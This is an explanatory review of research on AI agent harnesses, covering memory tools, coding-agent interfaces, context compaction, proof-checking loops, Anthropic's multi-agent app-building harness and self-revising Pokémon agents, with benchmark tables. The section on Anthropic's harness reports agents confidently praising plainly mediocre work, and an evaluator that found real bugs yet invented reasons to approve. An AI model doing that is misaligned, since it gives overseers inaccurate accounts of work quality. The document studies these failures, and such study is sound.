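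These rankings changed with the task. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to find pairs of programs that do the same thing among 200 candidates, embedding search scored highest, at 52%, because programs with similar purposes are good candidates for a match. Direct reading scored 44%. The recursive language model scored only 2% because it sorted the programs into broad groups and then had too many near-matches to compare. Mini-swe-agent had the best average across the four tasks, 68% against 60% for direct reading, but it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 58% to 42% on a search for people who met several conditions.

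### Which models gain most

Anthropic reports that file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance in Slay the Spire three times more than it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. According to Anthropic's documentation of its memory tool, Claude checks a folder before it starts a task, and can create, read, update and delete the files in it. The model therefore has to decide what notes to write and how to use them later, whereas with PRO-LONG the harness does all the recording. A better model can both write better notes and use them better, which may be why Fable 5 gained so much more in Slay the Spire, while PRO-LONG gave three very different models roughly similar gains on ARC-AGI-3.

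The Slay the Spire figure is hard to use as evidence because Anthropic gives only the ratio, without scores or the number of games. "Three times more" could refer to points gained or to percentage improvement, and the two measures can rank models differently. On NetHack, for instance, the log added more points to the score of the stronger model, GPT-5.6 (11.0, against 6.2 for Kimi K3), but multiplied it by less (1.8, against 2.2).

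Notes that help one model can hurt another. Cheng and colleagues gave the guides and summaries from their Gemini agent to two other models for five games each. Neither model won a game, but Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8.

Pham and colleagues found that weaker models tended to gain more from harnesses, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. Their averages across the four tasks, considered alongside their results on the memo task alone, suggest a more complicated pattern.

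| Model | Average, direct reading | Average, best harness | Memos, direct reading | Memos, mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 68.0% | 44% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 0% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 38.5% | 0% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained 56 points on the memos, the most it could. Kimi K2.6 had the most room to improve but gained nothing on them, and almost nothing on the other tasks. An aid seems to help most when a model is good enough to use it but still fails often without it. That range of ability depends on the task. With mini-swe-agent, Qwen3.8-27B gained only 14 points on the memos, but 66 on a task that involved tracing a chain of recorded computations.

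## Interfaces and context management for coding agents

Researchers have tested coding agents on the same kind of task since 2024, so we can track how much the same aids help as models improve. The usual test is SWE-bench, which gives the agent a bug report and the files from a real software project. The agent has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent hasn't seen. In 2024, a purpose-built editor and search tool raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate by more than half. By 2026, the strongest models did about as well with a plain command line. How the harness handled a long history still mattered a great deal, mainly when the context window was small.

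### An editor made for a model

Most programmers use an editor that marks mistakes and lets them jump between files. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models also need software designed for them, called an agent-computer interface. A person can ignore clutter on a screen, but every line sent to a model takes up context and may distract it. Many shell commands also print nothing when they succeed, so a model editing a file through the shell can't see what its edit did.

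SWE-agent therefore replaced the usual commands with a few simpler ones:

- The file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines, and states how many lines lie above and below them.
- The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A linter, which is a program that finds errors such as bad indentation, checks each edit. If the edit would break the code, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model the error.
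- A search returns at most 50 results. If there are more, it returns none and asks for a narrower query.
- Output from all but the last five steps shrinks to one line each.

Yang and colleagues settled the design on separate development tasks, then changed one part at a time on 300 test tasks with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No linter | 15.0% |
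| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Old output kept in full | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

A three-point difference is only nine tasks, so some of the smaller effects may be chance. The edit command made a difference of 23 tasks.

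The one-at-a-time search worked like search in text editors made for people, and the agent did worse with it than with no search commands. GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window. A person would probably have skimmed a few and tried a better query.

With only a Linux shell, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of the tasks when given a worked example and 7.3% without one. SWE-agent's interface raised the solve rate by 7.0 points when both agents had an example and by 9.0 points when neither did. Yang and colleagues also report a 10.7-point advantage, but that figure compares SWE-agent with an example to the shell agent without one.

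The linter was useful because one editing mistake tended to lead to more. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. About half of the unsolved tasks failed because the model's fix was wrong or too narrow, and a better editor would not have helped with those.

### The plain shell catches up

The SWE-agent developers later released mini-SWE-agent, the small harness with which GPT-5.6 Sol solved the memo task every time. It leaves out almost all of SWE-agent's interface and is close to the shell-only agent that did so badly in 2024. It is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool runs commands in bash, the standard Linux shell. It never shortens the history, so a run ends if the history outgrows the context window.

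Guo and colleagues collected published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. Across different harnesses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, a spread of 20 points, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a spread of about four. Both ranges mix models, so they don't establish that the spread between harnesses has shrunk. The 73.2% belongs to Opus 4 and the two higher scores to Opus 4.5. The 33.6% dates from June 2024, before the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that at least some of the other entries used. Without that score, the Sonnet range is 49.0% to 53.6%, about as narrow as the Opus range.

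Comparing mini-SWE-agent with fuller harnesses one model at a time is more informative. The table leaves out the model developers' own harnesses.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best fuller harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 |

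These results come from different sources and settings. For example, Opus 4.5 used extended thinking with mini-SWE-agent and scored 74.4% at medium effort, which would make the last gap 3.2 points. The trend is still fairly clear. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 with its own harness, but developers' scores can also include extra computation, such as generating several solutions and choosing one.

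More direct evidence suggests that strong models no longer need a special editor. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks. Opus 5 came within one task of its usual score, presumably because it could edit files through the shell instead. In 2024, removing GPT-4 Turbo's edit command had reduced the number of tasks it solved by more than 40%.

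Weaker models can still depend on such tools. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with bash alone and with additional tools for reading, searching and editing files. The study also used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
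|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

When the harness offered only bash, the smallest Nemotron model kept calling other tools it had learned to use in training, which ended 66% of its runs on Terminal-Bench. The largest model did slightly better with bash alone, and its cost per SWE-bench task fell by about half because it combined several operations in one command.

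Mistral Medium had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models when it had all the tools, but without them a third of its runs ended before it had edited any file. How much a model needs the tools seems to depend on how well it can do the particular job through the shell, which its overall score doesn't reliably predict.

### Changing the harness or just running it again

As with the Pokémon runs, a difference between two harnesses may be due only to chance. To check, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hard tasks, the same share as running the same harness again, while switching models changed 26%.

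On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The harness often affected cost more than success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks.

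Some pairings did produce real differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement could have been due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

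The gaps are wider on other benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses, with three runs each, and found a difference of up to 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash. In *OS-Bench* (2026), where agents adapt software to another operating system, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 of 91 Linux tasks with SWE-agent and 21 with OpenHands, another open-source harness. Part of such a gap can come from how well the testers connect a harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Still, the wider gaps are a reason not to assume that all harnesses are now equally good, particularly for weaker models and harder work.

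### Shortening old results

A coding agent's history fills up with source files, search results and test logs. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a simple way to make room for new ones. Lewis's harness, Yuj, keeps the complete record in memory but rebuilds the version that the model receives before each step:

1. New tool results enter in full.
2. Once the prompt would fill half the context window, the harness starts to shorten older results. The four newest always stay whole.
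3. A shortened result keeps its beginning and end, with a marker in the middle. Its character limit halves as its age doubles, where age is the number of newer results.
4. The task description and the model's own replies never change.

The rule is mechanical and needs no extra model calls. In one run it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The tested version of Yuj also corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands and reminded the model to try something else when it repeated a failing command or kept rereading without editing.

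In the control version, the model received the whole history, and the run stopped when the window was full. Lewis ran each task once with each version, using the same model, window size and time limit. The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compressed to run on less memory. Lewis counted solved tasks and, to give credit for partial repairs, also measured the average share of each task's initially failing tests that the agent's changes fixed.

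| Tasks | Window in tokens | Solved, control | Solved, Yuj's aids | Tests fixed, control | Tests fixed, Yuj's aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (169) | 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 28.0% | 49.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (169) | 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 53.8% | 60.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (169) | 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro (316) | 49,152 | 31 | 72 | 15.2% | 32.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro (316) | 262,144 | 101 | 99 | 44.8% | 44.5% |
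| FeatureBench (183) | 47,104 | 2 | 3 | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| FeatureBench (183) | 262,144 | 5 | 5 | 23.9% | 30.7% |

The aids produced large gains on SWE-bench when the context window was small, but none when it was ample. On FeatureBench, where the task is to add features, agents with the aids still fixed more tests at the largest window. This is weaker evidence because the comparison paired an earlier version of the aids with a later, corrected control.

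With the smallest window, 34 Verified tasks were solved only with the aids and five only without them. Shortening may have hidden something useful in some of those five, but a single run of each version isn't enough to rule out chance. A bigger window helped more than the aids did. The control solved 43 tasks with the smallest window and 102 with the largest, and adding the aids to the smallest window made up 29 of that 59-task difference.

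The aids worked by letting the agent continue. On the tight Verified runs, the model took about twice as many turns as in the control and read 80.7 million tokens instead of 37.8 million. Lewis didn't test the aids separately, but shortening occurred in 140 of these 169 runs and reminders in only 31, so shortening was probably responsible for most of the gain there. Reminders were much more common on SWE-bench Pro, where they appeared in almost half the runs.

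Lewis then tried the same settings on three other models, using the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, although the last increase could be due to chance. The benefit clearly didn't depend on one model. But Lewis had chosen the settings partly based on earlier runs on the same benchmarks, and the SWE-bench Pro set included only tasks that needed a lot of reading. The average gain on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller.

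The control was also easy to beat, because it stopped when its history grew too long, whereas Claude Code and OpenCode compact theirs and continue. Fan and colleagues compared several ways of compacting, including replacing old tool output with a short placeholder, having the model write summaries, and using placeholders first and summaries only if necessary. All had similar success rates, and the combination was usually the cheapest. Compared with no context management, these methods raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000.

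Fan and colleagues also gave the models a tool for retrieving the output that the harness had removed. In more than half of the settings that included the tool, no model ever used it, and it didn't improve accuracy. In PRO-LONG, by contrast, a searchable record helped a great deal. The difference is probably that a coding agent can usually recover the information by reopening a file or rerunning a test. That would also explain why Lewis's rule could remove so much text with so little harm.

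### Native and open-source harnesses

Developers often train a model with their own harness, and it may do worse with others. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when used with another. Commercial models seem more adaptable. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested two of them on 53 tasks involving software that runs AI models, with three runs per harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% with OpenAI's Codex. Opus 5 also scored 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent, but 69.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

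*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 36 much longer AI research and development tasks. Each task starts with a program that works but performs poorly, and the agent has two to 12 hours to improve it. Scores run from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code each attempted every task three times in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in their developer's own harness, which for Opus is Claude Code.

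Opus came first, GPT-5.5 second and Kimi third with every harness. When each task was scored by the best of three attempts, no model's average varied by more than 0.035 between harnesses. Averages over all attempts varied more. Kimi scored 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code, and 0.046 higher in OpenCode. The corresponding gains for GPT-5.5 were 0.019 and 0.014. If the average rises while the best result barely changes, the weaker attempts must have improved. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the harness mainly affected how consistent the models were from run to run. GPT-5.5's gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the larger is a quarter of the 0.076 by which it trailed Opus in Claude Code.

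The choice among these harnesses would matter little to a user who can run an agent several times and keep the best result, but it might matter to someone with only one attempt, especially with Kimi. The comparison also doesn't show that harness features are unimportant. Li and colleagues note that these general-purpose harnesses all manage a growing history in some way, so comparing them can't show how much worse an agent would do without that help.

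### When a coding aid matters

Suppose a fraction *f* of runs fail because they lack what an aid provides, and the aid would turn a fraction *r* of those failures into successes. Suppose it also spoils a fraction *b* of all runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The success rate then changes by

*f* × *r* − *b*.

In Lewis's tightest Verified test, the agent solved 34 of 169 tasks only with the aids and five only without them, a net gain of 17 percentage points. With ample room, the numbers were nine and 10, which is what one would expect from chance if the aids had no effect.

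The study by Fan and colleagues suggests that the gain shrinks mainly because far fewer runs overflow a larger window. Without context management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed a 32,000-token window, but only 8.7% overflowed a 128,000-token one. If the whole gain came from runs that overflowed, context management rescued about 45% of them at the smaller size and 31% at the larger, so it remained useful to those runs.

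The value of context management depends on the length of the task as well as the size of the context window. A million-token window is more than enough for most SWE-bench tasks, but an agent that works for days could fill it. A test on short tasks would underestimate how much context management helps on longer ones.

The same reasoning applies to editing tools. They kept many of GPT-4 Turbo's runs from failing because it often failed to edit files through the shell. A model that rarely has this problem gains little from them but still has to process their descriptions. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

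An aid also does little for a model that can't manage the rest of the task, as Kimi K2.6's results on the memo task suggested. In Liu and Han's tests, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 runs on the hard tasks overflowed the context window in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode avoided almost all of these overflows by compacting the history, but Qwen still failed most of the same tasks when using them.

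## Planners and checkers for proofs and long software builds

An agent that manages its history well can work for hours and still hand in a flawed result, because models often accept their own faulty work. Developers therefore add separate model calls to plan the task or check the result, such as the critics in the Pokémon harnesses. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) distinguishes between plans, which may help the agent complete the task, and checks, which may stop a wrong result from passing as complete. Both use extra computation, which can raise a score by itself.

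### A checking loop for olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems worth seven points each, and the answers must be full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a harness in which one model, without tools, both writes and checks the proofs:

1. The model drafts a solution. Its instructions tell it to justify every step and to offer a partial result rather than hide a gap.
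2. It reviews the draft and tries to improve it.
3. A separate call, the verifier, goes through the proof step by step and reports problems without fixing them. A "critical error" breaks the argument. A "justification gap" means that the conclusion may be right but the argument for it is incomplete.
4. An optional call reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model corrects the proof, or rewords a passage if it thinks the verifier misread it. The new version goes back to step 3.
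6. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times out of five, and gives up if serious problems keep appearing.

Huang and Yang tried this on the 2025 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and solved five of the six with each model. They compare this with *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new mathematics contests. There, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and picked the most promising one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

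In early runs, Gemini got hints on two problems, such as a suggestion to try induction. It later solved both without hints, but with more computation. MathArena also ran the code on a university contest held after the code was published, and Gemini scored 94.5% with the harness and 57.7% without it. This result is stronger evidence, because Huang and Yang couldn't have adjusted the harness to those problems and didn't run the test themselves.

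All three models failed Problem 6, which involves covering a grid with tiles. Gemini found an easy arrangement of 4,048 tiles, then tried to prove that no smaller number would work, but its proof relied on a false assumption about where tiles can lie. A checker can detect a false step like this, but the model still has to come up with a better idea.

### Checking or longer thinking

The 32-attempt baseline could use about a million reasoning tokens, since Gemini was allowed up to 32,768 per call. A pipeline run that needs no corrections takes seven calls, so it uses at most 230,000. But Huang and Yang ran the pipeline several times to get a solution, and they don't report how many runs or corrections it took, so the pipeline may have used more than the baseline in total.

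How the tokens were divided may matter more than how many there were. Gemini almost always used up its token allowance on the first draft, and 32 attempts that each hit that limit are not equivalent to one long attempt. Step 2 gave the model a second allowance to continue the same proof. Huang and Yang saw noticeable improvement at that step, before the verifier had written anything, so some of the gain probably came from longer thinking. One way to test this would be to keep every round of rewriting but replace the verifier's report with a plain request to look again, but they don't report doing so.

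A year later, the best models no longer needed the loop for this contest. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the 2026 problems with no harness or tools, and it scored 42 out of 42. A panel of three models judged all 24 of its solutions correct, and human experts graded one solution per problem and gave each full marks. Opus 5 could write up to 256,000 tokens per solution, nearly eight times Gemini's reasoning limit. It is also a better-trained model, so the higher limit only partly explains the result.

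In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's Codex harness with a loop in which a separate reviewer sees the proof but not the reasoning behind it. They counted a problem as solved only if the agent also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

| Model | Codex alone, IMO 2026 | With the review loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
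| Kimi K3 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Kimi's gain may have come from translating proofs into Lean rather than finding them. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) quotes an investor who gave the problems to Kimi K3 informally and says it scored 42 out of 42.

The loop still helped GPT-5.6 with harder work. On 100 tasks from Lean-Eval, a test of research-level mathematics, Codex alone solved 34 and stopped making progress after about 30 hours. With the loop, GPT-5.6 solved 63 in 150 hours. Running Codex alone for longer would therefore not have closed the gap. But the loop used more computation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and their system could also look up lemmas it had already proved. A fairer comparison would restart Codex whenever it stalled.

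### Why a model can catch its own mistakes

A model can spot an error it has just made, partly because a checker only has to notice one fault, while a solver has to find an idea and get every step right. Many errors are also partly random, so a second call may not repeat them. A fresh call also doesn't see the reasoning that led to the mistake, so it is less likely to be misled in the way o3 was by its own notes in Pokémon.

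Let *p* be the share of drafts that are correct, *t* the chance that one check passes a correct draft, and *f* the chance that it passes a wrong one. If the checks are independent, the share of correct proofs among those that pass *k* checks is

*p* × *t*^*k* / (*p* × *t*^*k* + (1 − *p*) × *f*^*k*).

With *p* = 10%, *t* = 95% and *f* = 30%, requiring one passed check raises the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 10% to 26%, and requiring five raises it to 97%. A mediocre checker can therefore be useful if the harness requires several passes.

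However, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) emphasises that repeated checks of the same proof are not independent. If 5% of the wrong drafts contain an error the checker never detects, only 62% of the accepted proofs are correct after five checks, and 57% after ten. The share falls because the extra checks reject more sound proofs, while proofs with an undetectable error always pass.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold-medal cutoff. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments, eight from each of two specially trained versions, gave it full marks. In an audit of 300 proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong ones. It also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones, but the system could still revise a rejected proof or submit it later,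 whereas accepting a wrong proof ended the search.

One of the accepted proofs deserved no points because it relied on a false claim of symmetry, and a simple counterexample disproved its answer. All three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks eight times each, so voting among them would not have caught the error.

A second checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. In the audit, one trained version on its own accepted eight wrong proofs. The other trained version rejected six of them, but the original version rejected only two. The original rejected 68% of wrong proofs overall, so it should have rejected five or six of the eight if its errors had been independent of the first checker's.

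Using another developer's model doesn't guarantee independence either. For the contest itself, Nemotron's own checkers and a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both overestimated Nemotron's score by about two points, on the same two problems. The same jury decided which proofs counted as correct in the audit, so the true rate of wrong acceptances may be higher than 1.1%.

Evidence from outside the model can expose errors that every checker misses. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoFyn, a harness that searches small cases for counterexamples and uses an algebra program to test calculations. The search can disprove a claim but cannot prove one. Every model with room to improve scored higher on the 2026 IMO with AutoFyn than in its developer's own coding agent. AutoFyn also explores several approaches and starts each round with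 a fresh context, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement.

### Anthropic's harness for building software

Software is easier to test than a proof, because a checker can run it. In 2026, Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. The engineer who built it had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The harness therefore divides the work among three agents:

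- The planner expands the request into a full specification. It leaves out technical details, because a mistake there would spread through everything built on it.
- The generator writes the software in stages called sprints, one feature at a time.
- The evaluator uses the running application through a browser, as a user would, and reports bugs.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, then revises this "contract" with the evaluator until they agree. One contract, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also grades the product's depth, function, appearance and code. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator has to fix the problems. The agents communicate through files.

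Separating the roles was not enough to produce a strict checker. In early runs, the evaluator tested superficially, and when it found real problems, it produced reasons to approve the work anyway. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgments they disagreed with, and rewrote the prompt, so the evaluator's standards came partly from a person.

Anthropic compared the harness with a single agent by asking for a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. *anthropic agent harness design*, a summary of Anthropic's post, gives the figures:

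| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Result | Games did not respond to input | Playable games |

The evaluator's reports were specific enough to act on. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, another summary, gives the example of a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of a drag, because nothing triggered the function that fills the area between them.

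The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution. Anthropic describes one run of each system, and the planner had turned the request into 16 features, so the harness was also attempting a more ambitious product. The $200 would have paid for about 22 runs of the single agent. If each had a 10% chance of producing a playable game, there would be a 90% chance that at least one did. Someone would still have to find the playable game, but starting each one and pressing a key would be enough.

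### Parts that a newer model didn't need

An earlier version of the harness, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, regularly cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early when it thought its context was running out, and compaction didn't fix this. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets and relied on compaction.

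When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer tried to simplify the harness further. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse without showing which part had mattered, so the engineer began removing them one at a time. Opus 4.6 could build coherently for over two hours without sprints, so the engineer removed them and had the evaluator check the work at the end of the build instead. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built applications with fewer features without it.

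The evaluator was no longer needed for work that Opus 4.6 did reliably alone, but it still helped with harder parts. The new harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button didn't record anything.

The evaluator couldn't judge the quality of the music because Claude can't hear. Claude could see web pages, but there was no clear standard for good visual design. In earlier experiments with websites, the engineer had written criteria for qualities such as originality and calibrated the evaluator with scored examples. Scores generally rose over successive rounds, yet the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs, and a phrase about "museum quality" made them look more alike. Even the first drafts,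 produced before the evaluator had given any feedback, were better than those from an agent whose prompt didn't include the criteria, so part of the benefit came from the criteria themselves.

### Checking compared with more attempts

A fair test of a checker compares it with a simpler method that uses the same amount of computation. For questions with short answers, the simpler method is usually to ask the model many times and take the most common answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this with seven other methods on mathematics questions, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With equal computation, none of the seven was reliably better. They were reliably worse in ten of the 36 comparisons, and in all ten the model was inspecting its own output.

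Mirzaei also had models choose the best of eight answers and compared the results with a vote among the same eight, so only the selection method differed. With the smallest model, voting beat choosing by 8.0 points on one test and 11.3 on the other. The gaps shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points with the largest model, which could be due to chance. With that model, rewriting answers after self-criticism still did worse than voting. One method was meant to retry whenever the model labeled its answer wrong, but the smallest model labeled every answer correct, so it never retried.

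These models are far weaker than the ones in the olympiad and software experiments, and choosing among answers improved with model size. Voting also works only when answers can match. Two correct proofs or working programs rarely have the same wording, so a harness that makes many attempts still needs another way to choose among them.

More attempts can also add little. When Moshkov and colleagues doubled the first-round attempts from one version of Nemotron, the score on 30 practice problems rose only from 135 to 139 out of 210. Using about the same number of extra tokens on a differently trained version instead raised the score to 159.

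With compute held equal, a checker's benefit depends on how it works. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a step-by-step checker was right on 87.6% of the answers it certified, compared with 82.9% for voting that used about the same number of output tokens. The voting figure covers only 35 answers, so two more correct answers would have closed the gap.

The difference was much larger in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which compared two ways of checking proofs with about 128,000 tokens each. Both could reject only about 5% of correct proofs. One method took a vote among overall verdicts and caught 41.4% of the faulty proofs. The other split each proof into parts, proposed specific errors and tested whether each was real, and it caught 86.2%.

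## Aids that agents write for themselves

People designed almost all of the aids described so far. In April 2025, someone who followed the Pokémon streams suggested letting the model write its own scaffolding and correct it after seeing the results. Another close watcher replied that this was probably easier than playing the game as a person does, but that current models couldn't do it because they didn't seem to understand their own flaws. The watcher admitted that nobody had prompted the models to think about those flaws. By August, Gemini was writing its own tools during a Pokémon run.

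The idea goes back at least to Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Voyager played Minecraft by writing short programs. When a program worked, Voyager saved it in a skill library and could reuse it in later tasks.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) counts an agent as revising its harness when it learns a reusable procedure, but as only using the harness when it adds entries to a log under fixed rules. A revision may make the agent worse, so the paper reserves "self-improvement" for gains that a comparison has established.

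### Continual Harness

Zhang's first harness for Gemini included helpers he had written himself, such as the one for boulder puzzles. For Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a modified version of an early game in the series, he replaced them with general tools for running code, editing notes and defining sub-agents, which are separate model calls with their own instructions. Gemini used these tools to build route finders and a battle adviser. It beat Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August 2025 and Pokémon Crystal in November.

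Gemini kept rewriting the battle adviser's instructions while it was losing to the Elite Four. It reached the Champion four times and won only the last battle. The rewriting may have helped, but Gemini also had many attempts, and people were still adjusting the main prompt and the built-in tools.

Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, tried to take people out of this process. Their agent can edit its system prompt, its memory, its sub-agents and its skills, which are saved routines such as a program for finding a path. It can make these edits whenever it chooses. In addition, every so many steps, a separate call to the same model, the refiner, reads the recent part of the run. It looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls, an objective with no progress or places the agent should have explored. It then makes four passes:

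1. It rewrites the system prompt to address the failures it found.
2. It creates sub-agents for tasks that keep coming up, and corrects or deletes existing ones.
3. It turns successful sequences of actions into skills and repairs code that crashed.
4. It fills gaps in memory and updates old entries.

The game then continues from the same point with the revised harness. Many earlier methods for improving prompts restart the task after each revision, which makes it hard to practise on a puzzle that appears only after hours of play.

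### How close it came to a hand-built harness

The experiment compared Continual Harness with two baselines on Pokémon Red and Emerald. The minimal harness supplied screenshots, a text map of nearby tiles, the buttons and a generic prompt. The expert harness was largely the one Karten and colleagues had built for the PokéAgent Challenge, with a pathfinder, a damage calculator, a chart of which attack types work best and a list of objectives. Each setup had at least three runs, and the main measure was the number of button presses needed to reach each milestone.

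Continual Harness started from the minimal harness and closed "a majority of the gap" to the expert one, according to Karten and colleagues, who give no single percentage. The comparison covers only the early part of each game, up to the third gym in Red and the second in Emerald. Most of the remaining gap arose inside gyms, where dialogue and long battles matter more than finding a route. A related Princeton thesis, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), reports a better result with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose self-built harnesses matched or exceeded the expert harness's efficiency through about 80% of the benchmark.

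The benefit depended on the model. These are the median results on a longer stretch of Emerald, up to the third gym:

| Gemini model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting with aids from an earlier run |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, at similar or higher cost |

Pro cut the cost by about 40%. Flash's results varied so much between runs that three points mean little. Flash-Lite did worse in every version of Continual Harness, presumably because it spent effort on aids that it couldn't write or use well.

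Most of the improvement over the minimal harness came from the skills, particularly those for navigation. The best tenth of the navigation skills at first produced routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest one, but soon produced routes less than 10% longer. The agents never used most of the skills they wrote, and the refiner mainly repaired a small set that they relied on.

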